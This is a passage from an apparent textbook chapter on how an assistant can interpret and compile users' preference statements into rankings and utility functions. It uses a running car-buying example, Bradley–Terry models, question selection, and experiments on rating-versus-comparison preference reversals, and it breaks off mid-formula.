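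Their statements take the form "p over q with T held constant", where T is a set of attributes. This gives the ceteris paribus reading if T contains all the other attributes and the strong reading if T is empty. The form also allows readings in between, as in "I prefer compacts to SUVs of the same age, whatever the gearbox", which is true of User One and orders eight pairs. Despite this range of statements, the time needed to check consistency and draw conclusions grows only polynomially.

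Suppose User One adds two comparisons between single cars to her three unconditional statements. She prefers the new automatic SUV (6) to the used automatic compact (5), and the new manual compact (7) to the new automatic SUV (6). Ceteris paribus reasoning now settles five of the nine open pairs. On the lexicographic assumption, the same two comparisons imply that age comes before size and size before gearbox, which settles all nine. Eight of these answers are right, but the ninth wrongly puts the new manual SUV (4) above the used automatic compact (5), because in a lexicographic model advantages in size and gearbox together cannot make up for a disadvantage in age.

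The assumption can also lead the assistant to apply a preference where it no longer holds. User Two agrees that the new manual compact (7) beats the new automatic SUV (6). The assistant would infer that the used manual compact (0) beats the used automatic SUV (3), because the model does not allow his preferred size to depend on the car's age. These extra conclusions help narrow a long list, but the assistant should probably check them before relying on them for a purchase.

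Conflicts between people are harder to resolve. If the two users share a car, then among the used cars User One will want a compact and User Two an SUV, and neither statement is an exception to the other. George and Ozaki (2025), in *On Middle Grounds for Preference Statements*, look for a set of statements that both users could accept. Each statement must follow from what at least one user said and must not contradict any single statement by the other, and the set should be as informative as possible. George and Ozaki prove that there may be no such set, or more than one.

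### Goals as preferences

Many statements of what people want, such as the goal "I want a compact", name no alternative. Wellman and Doyle (1991), in *Preferential Semantics for Goals*, interpret a goal as a comparison between having the thing and not having it:

p is a goal if and only if (p, r) ≽ (¬p, r) for every r

Here r is everything else about the outcome. This resembles Brogan's definition of "good" as better than its negation, except that everything else is held constant. The goal is strict if the preference is strict in at least one case.

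"Compact" is a goal for User One because she prefers the compact in all four matching pairs. The same rule gives a plausible meaning to "I like new cars". That statement is true of her because she prefers a new car to a used one of the same size and gearbox, even though the new manual SUV (4) is not "good" by her standard. The assistant can therefore treat a general monadic statement as a dyadic one, but it learns nothing about her standard from it.

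User Two's preference between compacts and SUVs reverses with the car's age, so neither "compact" nor "SUV" is a goal for him. Wellman and Doyle discuss a similar case, a person who wants to wear a raincoat in the rain but not when it is dry. We can restrict the goal of wearing a raincoat to rainy days, or look for a deeper goal, such as staying dry. Similarly, "compact" is a goal for User Two among new cars, and his deeper goal may be a car that lasts.

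Goals give only a partial ranking. If User One's goals are "compact", "new" and "automatic", they settle the same 19 pairs as her three comparisons. Treating one goal as everything she wants is worse, because it can rank outcomes wrongly. Wellman and Doyle give the example of a hungry monkey whose goal is to have bananas. Many outcomes with bananas are worse than many without, because the monkey might get them only after a long delay or slip on a peel along the way. Likewise, an assistant whose only objective is a compact would be indifferent between User One's best compact (9) and her worst (3), and would choose the worst over a new automatic SUV (6). In *A Logic of Relative Desire*, Doyle, Shoham and Wellman similarly object that absolute goals cannot express degrees of satisfaction or preferences between goals.

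Planning programs commonly break goals into parts, but this is not always safe. User Two may want a car that is both new and compact. If the program settles on a compact first and then finds only used ones, he ends up with a car rated 1 or 0 when he could have had a used SUV rated 3 or 2.

### Likes and dislikes

Since every car in the example is either a compact or an SUV, the goals "a compact" and "not an SUV" pick out the same cars. In conversation, though, "I like compacts" expresses a desire and "No SUVs" expresses a rejection, and bipolar approaches represent the two separately. Kaci explains that desires and rejections also combine differently. Each new rejection shrinks the set of acceptable options, while each new desire enlarges the set of options that would please the user.

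On the eight cars, the two remarks have these effects:

| Remark and treatment | Cars the assistant may offer | Ranking that follows |
|---|---|---|
| "No SUVs", as a rejection | the four compacts | none among the compacts |
| "I like compacts", as a wish | all eight | each compact above the SUV of the same age and gearbox |
| "I like compacts", as a requirement | the four compacts | none among the compacts |

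An assistant that treats a like as a requirement will reject everything that doesn't satisfy it. If the dealer has only used cars, the assistant will show User Two the two compacts (1 and 0) and hide the two SUVs he would rather have (3 and 2).

The mistake gets worse as the user says more, because each like that the assistant treats as a requirement leaves fewer cars to show her. Suppose User One says she likes compacts, new cars and automatics. Seven of the eight cars have at least one of these features, but only one has all three. If somebody else has bought that car, the assistant will report that nothing suits her, although three of the remaining cars are good by her own standard.

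The opposite mistake is to treat a rejection as a mild dislike. A buyer may say "No SUVs" because her garage is too low for one. If the assistant only lowers the scores of SUVs, a new automatic SUV could still rank above a used manual compact, even though it wouldn't fit in her garage. An assistant that records rejections and dislikes separately can first remove the cars she rejects and then rank the rest by her preferences.

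Kaci concedes that it is rarely, if ever, easy to tell whether a preference is a rejection or a wish. "No SUVs" sounds final, but User One could say it carelessly and miss her third-best car. The assistant could ask whether, if a new automatic SUV were the only car left, she would take it or buy nothing. If she would take it, she dislikes SUVs but does not reject them all.

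## Turning statements into a utility function

Once an assistant has decided how to read a buyer's statements, it can store them in a graph, as a CP-net does, or convert them into a utility function. A utility function makes cars easier to compare, because the assistant calculates a number for each car and picks the car with the higher number instead of searching for a chain of flips. Brafman and Domshlak call the conversion "preference compilation". Its drawback is that a utility function ranks every pair of cars, including pairs the buyer has said nothing about.

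### Inequalities between weights

The simplest utility function gives each attribute value a weight and adds the weights up:

u(car) = w(size) + w(age) + w(gearbox)

A statement then becomes an inequality. "I prefer red cars to blue ones" becomes w(red) > w(blue), and any set of weights that satisfies all the inequalities is a candidate for the buyer's utility function. Weights of 15 for red and 10 for blue satisfy this inequality, as do weights of 2 and 1.

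User One prefers compacts to SUVs, new cars to used ones and automatics to manuals. Only differences between weights matter here, so we can set the weights of "SUV", "used" and "manual" to 0. Her statements then hold exactly when the weights c (compact), n (new) and a (automatic) are all positive. Her actual weights of 3, 4 and 2 meet this condition, but so do 1, 10 and 1, which describe a buyer who prefers any new car to any used one.

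Further statements narrow the choice of weights. If she says age matters more than size, and size more than gearbox, then n > c > a. If she also prefers the used automatic compact to the new manual SUV, then c + a > n, which rules out the weights 1, 10 and 1. Any weights that satisfy these inequalities rank the eight cars as she does.

An additive function over ten two-valued attributes needs only 20 weights, compared with 1,024 utilities if each outcome has its own. But an additive function can't make a preference about one attribute depend on another. In Brafman and Domshlak's example, if you prefer your coffee with milk, you must also prefer your tea with milk. User Two prefers compacts to SUVs among new cars, which requires w(compact) > w(SUV), but SUVs to compacts among used cars, which requires the reverse, so no additive function fits his preferences.

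The usual solution is to give some attributes a joint weight. For example, a new compact could get 6, a new SUV 4, a used SUV 2 and a used compact 0, with 1 more for an automatic. The eight totals then run from 7 to 0 in User Two's order, though most differ from his actual utilities. But the designers must know which attributes to combine. If they guess wrong, the form of the function may contradict what the user says.

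### Choosing among the candidates

Consistent statements usually fit many utility functions. If the assistant has data on earlier buyers, it can use the most probable function, or keep them all and weight each by its probability. Weighting needs some care. Brafman and Domshlak describe equally likely rankings that each have a different winner but all have the same runner-up. An assistant that recommends the item most likely to come first will never suggest the runner-up, although it is probably the safest choice.

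Without probabilities, the assistant can minimize the worst possible regret. Regret is the utility a user loses by getting the recommended option instead of her favourite. Suppose the buyer is either User One or User Two, and the dealer has only the used automatic compact (5 for User One, 1 for User Two) and the used automatic SUV (2 for User One, 3 for User Two). User Two loses 2 points if the assistant recommends the compact, and User One loses 3 if it recommends the SUV, so the assistant should recommend the compact.

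But if we double all of User Two's utilities, which changes none of his preferences, the compact would leave him 4 points worse off and the assistant should switch to the SUV. Brafman and Domshlak therefore treat minimax regret as an intuitive heuristic, since differences in utility have no clear meaning except in special cases.

### Counting steps in a graph

McGeachie and Doyle (2002), in *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, derive utilities without choosing weights. They draw a graph with a node for each outcome and an arrow from the better outcome to the worse one wherever a ceteris paribus statement orders a pair. If the statements are consistent, the graph has no cycles, and an outcome's position in it can serve as its utility. McGeachie and Doyle define four ways to measure position. Applied to User One's three statements, they give these utilities:

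| Function | Utility of an outcome | Car with all three preferred features | With two | With one | With none |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimizing | Length of the longest path that starts there | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Descendant | Number of outcomes that arrows lead to from there | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Maximizing | Length of the longest path in the graph, minus that of the longest path that ends there | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
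| Topological | Place in a list that puts each outcome above all those it beats | 7 | 3 to 6 | 1 to 4 | 0 |

The first three functions leave some ties but never rank two of User One's cars in the wrong order. That is partly luck, because the three features matter about equally to her. For the buyer with weights of 1, 10 and 1, all three functions would wrongly rank the used automatic compact above the new manual SUV.

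The functions differ most in how they treat outcomes that no statement covers. If a buyer says only "Among new cars, I prefer compacts to SUVs", the minimizing function gives used cars the same utility as new SUVs, and the maximizing function gives them the same utility as new compacts. The buyer's statement doesn't determine which function to use, and the choice is the same as the one between Kaci's pessimistic and optimistic rankings.

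The method can also be slow, because each additional feature doubles the number of outcomes. McGeachie and Doyle give an example in which four rules about four features arrange all 16 outcomes in a single chain. McGeachie's 2002 master's thesis, also titled *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, reduces the work by dividing the features into independent groups. Each group gets its own utility function, and linear inequalities determine each function's weight. If ten features split into five independent pairs, the program needs five graphs of four nodes instead of one with 1,024.

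### A weight for every combination

Domshlak and Joachims (2007), in *Efficient and non-parametric reasoning over user preferences*, give a weight to every combination of attribute values, so they don't have to know which attributes to combine. Three two-valued attributes yield 26 descriptions, from single values such as "new" and "compact" to full descriptions such as "used manual SUV". A new automatic compact matches seven of them, and its utility is the sum of their weights. With enough weights, the function can express any ranking. For User Two, a negative weight on "used compact" is enough to reverse his usual preference for compacts.

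A general statement becomes an inequality between the descriptions it mentions. "I prefer compacts to SUVs" becomes w(compact) > w(SUV). Domshlak and Joachims take this to mean that a user who knows only that one car is a compact and the other an SUV will choose the compact. The user need not prefer every compact to every SUV, or even every compact to an otherwise identical SUV.

Suppose User Two says "I prefer compacts to SUVs", "Among used cars I prefer SUVs" and "I prefer new cars to used ones". The program requires the preferred side to win by at least 1:

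w(compact) − w(SUV) ≥ 1

w(SUV) + w(used SUV) − w(compact) − w(used compact) ≥ 1

w(new) − w(used) ≥ 1

It picks the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. If all weights count equally in that sum, "compact" and "new" get ½, "SUV" and "used" get −½, "used SUV" gets 1, "used compact" gets −1 and everything else gets 0. A new compact then has a utility of 1, a new SUV 0, a used SUV 0 and a used compact −1.

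The exception for used cars needed no special procedure, because the first two inequalities are compatible. But the new SUV and the used SUV tie, although User Two clearly prefers the new one. The ceteris paribus reading of his third statement would have ranked the new SUV higher. Here the statement constrains only the weights of "new" and "used", and the weight of "used SUV" cancels their effect.

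Ten attributes give 59,048 descriptions, too many to handle comfortably one by one. The program avoids listing them by using a kernel, a formula that gives the number of descriptions two cars share. Cars that share k attribute values share 2^k − 1 descriptions, so a new automatic compact and a new automatic SUV share three: "new", "automatic" and "new automatic". The program needs only these numbers to find the utilities. Solving a problem with 64 general statements took less than a tenth of a second on average.

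If a user's statements contradict each other, the program can violate some inequalities, with a penalty that grows with the size of the violation. It can also use monadic statements such as "I like new cars", which becomes w(new) > 0, in line with Chisholm and Sosa's definition of "good" as better than something neutral. But this sets the standard for "good" at zero for every user in every conversation, so the program can't represent a buyer who calls a car good only by comparison with other used cars. Zero is also the utility of a car about which the program has no information.

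Picking the smallest weights also assumes that most weights are close to zero and that large ones become rapidly less likely (a Gaussian prior). This seems reasonable for a buyer who cares about a few features, but less so for one with many specific requirements.

Domshlak and Joachims ran a larger version of their earlier film-rating test on two collections of ratings. With all the general statements included, the best utility functions put about 28% of film pairs in the wrong order in one collection and 26% in the other. The rules behind those statements had error rates of 24% and 16% when applied directly to pairs of films, but unlike the utility functions, they didn't have to produce a consistent ranking.

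Weights on combinations of five or more attribute values clearly reduced errors when the program had many general statements, but gave no advantage when it had only comparisons of single films. This makes sense because a general statement names the combination that matters, while a viewer could prefer one film to another for dozens of reasons.

In a second test, the program had to find ten films that a person would like. A simulated viewer repeatedly marked the best films in a list of ten, and the program learned from each choice. It did better with monadic generalizations, four to six per person on average, and the first of them brought most of the improvement. Domshlak and Joachims explain that someone who likes both Westerns and romances may never get to express the taste for romances if the first list contains a Western but no romances. As before, the rules were derived from each person's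 own ratings, which probably makes general statements look more useful than they are.

### Statements as noisy evidence

Writing a statement as an inequality rules out every utility function that violates it. Since people are inconsistent, an assistant may do better to treat statements as evidence that makes some utility functions more likely than others. This requires estimating how likely a user with given utilities is to make each statement.

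For comparisons, the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, named after a paper that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(a over b) = σ(u(a) − u(b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. If two cars have equal utility, the user picks each half the time. If car a's utility is 1 point higher, she picks it 73% of the time, and if it is 3 points higher, 95% of the time.

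A monadic statement can have the same form, with the user's standard t in place of the second car:

P("a is good") = σ(u(a) − t)

Suppose the assistant thinks the buyer is equally likely to be User One or User Two. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the buyer is User One, given a remark, is the chance that User One would make that remark divided by the sum of each user's chance of making it.

| Remark | Chance for User One | Chance for User Two | Probability of User One afterwards |
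|---|---|---|---|
| "This used automatic compact is better than that used automatic SUV" | σ(5 − 2) = 0.95 | σ(1 − 3) = 0.12 | 0.89 |
| "This used automatic compact is good", with t = 4.5 | σ(5 − 4.5) = 0.62 | σ(1 − 4.5) = 0.03 | 0.96 |
| The same remark, with t equally likely to be 4.5 or 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.71 |

If the assistant knows the standard, "good" is the stronger evidence, because User Two would hardly ever say it about this car. But a buyer thinking only of used cars might have a standard of 0.5, and User Two could easily call the car good by that standard. The remark then has two explanations, that the buyer likes the car or that the standard is low. Hearing it also raises the probability of the low standard from 0.5 to 0.71.

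A second monadic remark can separate the two explanations. If the buyer adds that the used automatic SUV is not good, the probability of User One rises to 0.91, slightly higher than after the direct comparison. The standard is still unknown, but a buyer who calls one car good and the other not good by the same standard has implied that the first is better. The inference fails if the standard changed between the two remarks.

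### The missing zero point

Adding a constant to every utility changes no comparison, because the constant cancels:

(u(a) + k) − (u(b) + k) = u(a) − u(b)

If we subtract 10 from all of User One's utilities, her favourite car falls from 9 to −1 and her least favourite from 0 to −10. She would still answer every comparison with the same probabilities, so no number of comparisons among the eight cars could reveal whether she finds all of them bad. An assistant trained on such comparisons would recommend the new automatic compact with equal confidence in both cases.

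Badly chosen questions can leave more than one constant undetermined. If the assistant only ever asks buyers to compare compacts with compacts and SUVs with SUVs, we can add any number to the utilities of all the compacts without changing any answer. We then can't tell from the data which kind is better.

The formula treats the standard in a monadic statement as a ninth car with utility t, and "good" means that a car's utility is higher than t. If User One calls her top four cars good and the rest not good, the assistant can place her standard between 4 and 5 on the scale that her comparisons provide. If all the utilities were 10 points lower and her standard were still 4.5, she would call nearly every car bad, so the assistant would notice the difference.

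But the ninth car doesn't fix an absolute scale. Adding 10 to all the utilities and to the standard doesn't change how likely the buyer is to call any car "good" or "not good". An assistant can learn that a car is half a point above the buyer's standard, but not how satisfied she would be with a car that just meets it. A demanding buyer and an easygoing one who both call a car good may value it very differently.

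### When comparisons reveal strength

A single comparison shows which car a buyer prefers, not by how much. Repeated comparisons can show more, because the Bradley–Terry formula works in reverse:

u(a) − u(b) = ln(P / (1 − P))

If User One picks the used manual compact over an otherwise identical SUV 95% of the time, the utility gap is about 3. If she picks it only 73% of the time, the gap is about 1. We infer the strength of her preference from how often she makes mistakes or changes her mind.

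This works only if her errors depend on the size of the gap, and in the same way for every pair. Suppose two cars are identical except that one costs $50 less. Nearly everyone will pick the cheaper one every time, so the model infers a huge gap, although $50 is a small part of the price. The inferred gaps also depend on how careful the user is, so we can't tell a strong preference from careful answering by her choices alone. If User One made her choices with half as much noise, so that P = σ(2 × gap), a rate of 95% would mean a gap of 1.5 instead of 3.

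If the data contain no errors, no finite gap between scores fits them best. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, consider data in which the option with the higher true score always wins. Training can then always improve the fit by moving the two scores further apart. The model gives the observed choice a probability of 73% with a gap of 1 and more than 99.99% with a gap of 10. If the designers limit the size of the scores, training will stop somewhere. The data will still determine the order of the options, but the gaps will partly reflect that limit.

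Other questions measure strength of preference more directly. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if a person's preferences between gambles satisfy a few conditions, her utilities can predict which gambles she will accept. The assistant could ask User One to choose between getting the new manual compact for certain and a gamble between her favourite car and her least favourite. If her utilities in the table also describe how she gambles, she will be indifferent when the chance of winning the favourite is 7/9, or 78%. For the used automatic compact, the figure is 56%. Brafman and Domshlak doubt that ordinary users could answer such questions without much help. The answers don't supply a zero point either, since adding 10 to every utility leaves both percentages the same.

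Users sometimes volunteer how strong their preferences are. McGeachie (2007), in *The Local Geometry of Multiattribute Tradeoff Preferences*, interprets "Colour is five times as important as price" to mean that utility rises five times as fast when the colour improves as when the price does. User One could truthfully say that having a new car matters twice as much to her as having an automatic, which gives the equation n = 2a. Numerical attributes are harder because the meaning of "five times" depends on whether the price is in dollars or thousands of dollars, and a buyer who says it probably has no unit in mind.

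### When Bradley–Terry is false

In the Bradley–Terry model, the odds of choosing A over B and B over C determine the odds of choosing A over C. If a buyer picks A over B three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1. If she also picks B over C at 3 to 1, the model implies that she picks A over C at 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. If she actually picks A over C 75% of the time, no utilities fit all three pairs.

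Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove what training finds in such cases. It finds the Bradley–Terry model whose probabilities are closest to the real ones, on average over the pairs in the data. "Closest" refers to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts outcomes that follow another. A pair that appears more often in the data counts for more, so the result depends on which questions the assistant asked as well as on what the buyer prefers. For the three cars, the best fit is as follows:

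| Choice | Real frequency | Fit if all pairs are equally common | Fit if A and C meet ten times as often as the other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 75% | 68% | 64% |
| B over C | 75% | 68% | 64% |
| A over C | 75% | 82% | 76% |

The model still ranks the cars correctly here, but neither set of gaps matches how strongly the buyer prefers one car to another. The model does worse with a buyer who picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 75% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives the cars equal utility and predicts 50% for every pair, so the assistant would treat the buyer as indifferent despite their clear preference within each pair.

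More data doesn't remove this kind of error. Pukdee and colleagues trained models on artificial comparisons. When the comparisons followed a Bradley–Terry model, increasing their number from 128 to 131,072 reduced the average error in the predicted probabilities from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points. When they didn't, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points, even though the learned scores were approaching the best possible under a Bradley–Terry model.

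The paper also shows that a Bradley–Terry model fits the data exactly if the winners and losers are drawn independently from two separate sources. An option's score is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among the winners to its frequency among the losers. This condition may fail if, for example, someone produces each winner by editing the loser, because the two are then related. A designer who controls how the comparisons are made can take this into account.

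### Choosing the next question

Users will answer only a few questions, so the assistant should choose them well. One approach is to pick the question with the highest expected information, which is the average amount by which its answer will reduce uncertainty. We can measure uncertainty in bits. The assistant has 1 bit of uncertainty when User One and User Two are equally likely, and 0 bits when it is sure which is the right one.

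Suppose the system can ask either "Is the used automatic compact better than the used automatic SUV?" or "Is the used automatic compact good?", and knows that the standard is 4.5. After a "yes" to the comparison, the probability of User One is 0.89, and after a "no" it is 0.05, so the expected information gain is 0.60 bits. After a "yes" to the rating question, the probability is 0.96. But a "no" is twice as likely as a "yes" and leaves the probability at 0.28, because User One would often say that a car only half a point above her standard isn't good. The expected gain from the rating question is therefore only 0.34 bits.

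So the comparison is the better question to ask, even though hearing "good" was more informative. The rating would be more informative if the standard were 3, halfway between the two users' utilities for the car, but it would still provide only 0.47 bits.

The choice of cars matters at least as much as the form of the question. If the assistant asks whether the new automatic compact is better than the new automatic SUV, it can't tell the two users apart from the answer, because both give the compact a utility of 9 and the SUV a utility of 6.

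Information is useful to the buyer only if it improves the recommendation. A second approach is therefore to calculate how much better the recommended car will be, on average, after the answer. Suppose the dealer has only the two used automatics. Without asking, the assistant should recommend the compact, with an expected utility of 3. If it knew who the buyer was, it could always recommend the right car and achieve an average of 4. The questions fall between these limits:

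| Question | Expected information | Expected utility of the recommended car | Gain over not asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the compact better than the SUV? | 0.60 bits | 3.81 | 0.81 |
| Is the compact good? (t = 4.5) | 0.34 bits | 3.40 | 0.40 |
| Is the compact good? (t is 4.5 or 0.5) | 0.18 bits | 3.38 | 0.38 |

Uncertainty about the standard halves the information from the rating but hardly affects its value for the decision. With or without that uncertainty, the assistant will recommend the compact after a "yes" and the SUV after a "no", and its recommendation will be correct about equally often. If the dealer also has the new automatic compact, which is both users' favourite, asking a question first would not improve the recommendation, although the comparison would still provide 0.60 bits about which user the buyer is.

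Real systems have to consider far more than two possible users. Brafman and Domshlak point out that they also need a recommendation ready after every answer, because there is no way to know how many questions a user will put up with. The assistant can learn faster by showing several cars at once. If User One picks her favourite from four, she has made three comparisons. The assistant can also generalize from each answer. If it assumes that preferences about size don't depend on the gearbox, it can apply a choice between two used automatics to used manuals as well. The more it assumes, the fewer questions it needs to ask, but a wrong assumption will lead it to apply an answer to cars for which that answer doesn't hold.

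The comparison did better in this example partly because the two users rank the cars differently. Suppose the assistant instead has to tell User One from a fussier user, whose utility for every car is 4 points lower but whose standard is also 4.5. Every comparison between cars is then worth 0 bits, because both users would answer it the same way. The question "Is the used automatic compact good?" is still worth 0.34 bits, because the car is half a point above the standard for User One and 3.5 points below it for the fussier user.

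## When people's ratings and comparisons disagree

The formulas for noisy answers use the same utility for a car whether the buyer compares it with another car or calls it good. They allow for slips and changes of mind, but not for a buyer who weighs a car's features differently when she sees it on its own. No single set of utilities fits both kinds of answer from such a buyer, and experiments since the 1970s suggest that many people weigh features this way.

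### Judging one thing at a time

Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 students how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new. The other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students saw both, while others saw only one and believed the shop had no other. Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, gives the average prices:

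| Dictionary | Students who saw only this one | Students who saw both |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 entries, like new | $24 | $19 |
| 20,000 entries, torn cover | $20 | $27 |

The $4 gap among students who saw one dictionary could be chance (p = 0.1), but the reversal as a whole was highly significant.

Hsee's explanation is that some attributes are hard to judge alone. Few students know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but a torn cover is clearly a defect. Students who saw only one dictionary therefore judged it mostly by its cover, while those who saw both could tell that one had twice as many entries.

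If this is right, making the hard attribute easier to judge should remove the reversal. Hsee tested the prediction on 202 students with two CD players, one with less distortion and the other with room for more discs. All the students learned that less distortion meant better sound. Some also learned that most players on the market had between 0.002% and 0.012%. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, give the average prices:

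| What students knew and saw | 5 discs, 0.003% distortion | 20 discs, 0.01% distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Range unknown, saw both | $228 | $204 |
| Range unknown, saw one | $212 | $256 |
| Range known, saw both | $222 | $186 |
| Range known, saw one | $222 | $177 |

One sentence about the range was enough to bring the separate prices into line with the joint ones.

Hsee and colleagues also asked 294 students to rate a college applicant from 0 to 10 on the basis of an unfamiliar exam. Students who knew nothing about the exam rated a score of 1,100 almost as highly as a score of 1,400 (5.1 and 5.8). Those who knew that the average was 1,250 gave 4.6 and 4.7 to scores of 1,100 and 1,200, but 6.4 and 6.8 to scores of 1,300 and 1,400. They seem to have used the average as a standard and rated the applicant mostly by whether the score was above or below it. Students who knew the best and worst possible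 scores spread their ratings from 3.0 to 8.3.

Judging something against a narrow comparison class can also mislead. In another of Hsee's studies, some students imagined that a friend gave them a $45 scarf from a shop whose scarves cost $5 to $50. Others imagined getting a $55 coat from a shop whose coats cost $50 to $500. The students who imagined the scarf thought their friend was more generous, although the coat cost more.

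Suppose User One reads listings that give each car's length in millimetres but don't say whether it's a compact or an SUV. When she sees two cars side by side, she can tell which is shorter, so she uses her usual utilities. When she sees only one, she can't tell whether it's long or short, so she gives it 1.5 points for size, halfway between 3 for a compact and 0 for an SUV. She then rates the new manual SUV 5.5 and the used automatic compact 3.5, so only the SUV meets her standard of 4.5 for "good". But if she sees both together, she prefers the compact (5 to 4). An assistant that treats all these answers as noisy reports of one set of utilities will estimate values somewhere in between, and may conclude that she is careless.

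### Choosing and pricing

In the dictionary and CD-player studies, all the students named prices, whether they saw one item or both. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, changed the question as well. They asked 173 male students to choose between pairs of imaginary bets and, about an hour later, to name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. One pair was:

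| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 99% to win $4 | 1% to lose $1 | $3.95 |
| Riskier | 33% to win $16 | 67% to lose $2 | $3.94 |

Over six such pairs, the students chose the safer bet about half the time. In 83% of those cases, they later put a higher price on the riskier bet. Of the 173 students, 127 did this for every pair in which they had chosen the safer bet. When students chose the riskier bet, they later priced the safer one higher only 6% of the time.

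Lichtenstein and Slovic considered whether careless answers could explain these reversals. The version of that explanation that fit the data best implied that the two kinds of reversal would be equally common, but they clearly were not. The students did not seem indifferent either, since they reported equally strong preferences whether or not they later reversed them.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people price a bet by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards, usually not far enough. The students' prices averaged $3.56 above expected value for the riskier bets and 7 cents below it for the safer ones. A choice has no such starting point, so the chance of winning counts for more. Reversals were less frequent when a different group of students named the most they would pay for a bet, because this group overpriced the riskier bets by less.

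The effect persisted when people played for real money. Of 14 students who played the bets on a roulette wheel after careful instruction, six reversed every time they chose the safer bet and five sometimes did. Lichtenstein and Slovic later replicated the finding in Las Vegas in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

"I'd pay $15,000 for that one" is a numerical monadic statement, and a shopping assistant might well ask for a statement like it. If buyers price cars as the students priced bets, features already measured in dollars, such as resale value, will probably influence the prices they name more than the choices they make.

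### How steady the answers are

The pairs in these experiments were unusual. Hsee set an attribute that is hard to evaluate against one that is easy to evaluate, and Lichtenstein and Slovic set a large prize against a high chance of winning. Their results show that the assumption of a single utility can fail, but not how often it fails for ordinary items.

Jones, Brun and Boyer (2011), in *Initial Perspectives From Preferences Expressed Through Comparisons*, provide better evidence on that point. In several studies, more than 200 people rated and compared films and television series. When someone preferred one film in a comparison, their ratings agreed 92.5% of the time, but when they called two films equal, their ratings were equal only 42.7% of the time.

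The number of points on the rating scale may explain some of the disagreement about ties. Judging by their comparisons, some participants needed only three levels to sort their films and others needed nine. On a five-star scale, a person who needs three levels has to choose more or less arbitrarily between neighbouring stars, and a person who needs nine has to give the same rating to some films she likes more than others.

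A user may also rate the same item differently on different days. Amatriain, Pujol and Oliver (2009) studied this variation in *I Like It... I Like It Not*. Such noise limits how accurately any system can predict ratings. If User One is equally likely to rate a car 4 or 6 depending on the day, the best prediction is 5, and it will be wrong by a point every time. *Estimating the Magic Barrier of Recommender Systems* describes an attempt to measure this limit on a commercial film site.

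Comparisons seem to be steadier than ratings. In *Comparisons Instead of Ratings* (2011), Jones, Brun and Boyer report that comparisons were almost 20% more stable across two sessions fifteen days apart. This figure may slightly overstate how much steadier comparisons are. A comparison has only three possible answers (one, the other or a tie), so a small change in taste that moves a rating by a star may not change the comparison.

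Some of the instability in ratings comes from the scale rather than the person's taste. *Resorting Media Ratings* describes how people's ratings of films and books drift and cluster at the extremes, until excellent works are hard to tell from mediocre ones. Different people also use the same scale differently, which Webb and Picinali (2025) cite in *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* as a reason to have listeners compare audio clips instead of scoring them.

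Comparisons have a different set of problems:

- **Number.** A full set of pairs grows with the square of the number of items, so most systems can ask about only a fraction of them.
- **Effort.** Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, point out that a person has to keep two items in mind, which is demanding for long texts or videos. Jones and colleagues' participants found comparisons easier than ratings, but most people can compare two familiar films without watching them again.
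- **Order.** *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) warns that two-way judgments of audio are especially prone to favour whichever clip came last.
- **Cycles.** Fewer than half of the participants in one of Jones and colleagues' experiments gave answers that went in a circle during a three-minute session, and most of those did so only once or twice.

Most of the cycles involved ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how ties can produce a cycle, using 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between consecutive cups, so a drinker will call each such pair equal, yet she may clearly prefer the first cup to the last. An assistant that assumes ties carry over from one pair to the next will conclude that she likes all the cups equally. It would do better to interpret "equal" as meaning that the two cups are too similar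 for her to tell which she prefers.

### When comparing beats scoring

It may seem that scores must contain at least as much information as comparisons, because we can always turn scores into a ranking. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested this with seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. Each task had 100 workers. Some gave a number for every item, and the rest picked the item with the higher value from each pair. The researchers then turned the numbers into rankings and counted errors:

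| Task | Errors when comparing | Errors when scoring | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of advertising taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages of people in photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
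| Pitches of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing was faster and more accurate than scoring in every task. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two things by scoring each and checking which score is higher. If they did, comparing and scoring should have about the same error rate.

Only the tagline and search result tasks resemble preference judgments, and their gaps are two of the smaller ones. These tasks had no right answers, so "error" means that workers disagreed with each other. Such disagreement need not be a mistake when people state preferences, since two buyers who disagree about a car may both be right about what they want.

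A comparison still tells us less than an accurate score, so fewer errors per answer don't guarantee a better estimate of the utilities. Shah and colleagues worked out when they do. Suppose there are d items and n answers, spread evenly. Scores have random errors with variance σc², and comparisons are subject to random errors with variance σo². For the best method in the worst case, the average squared error per item is

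scoring: dσc² / n

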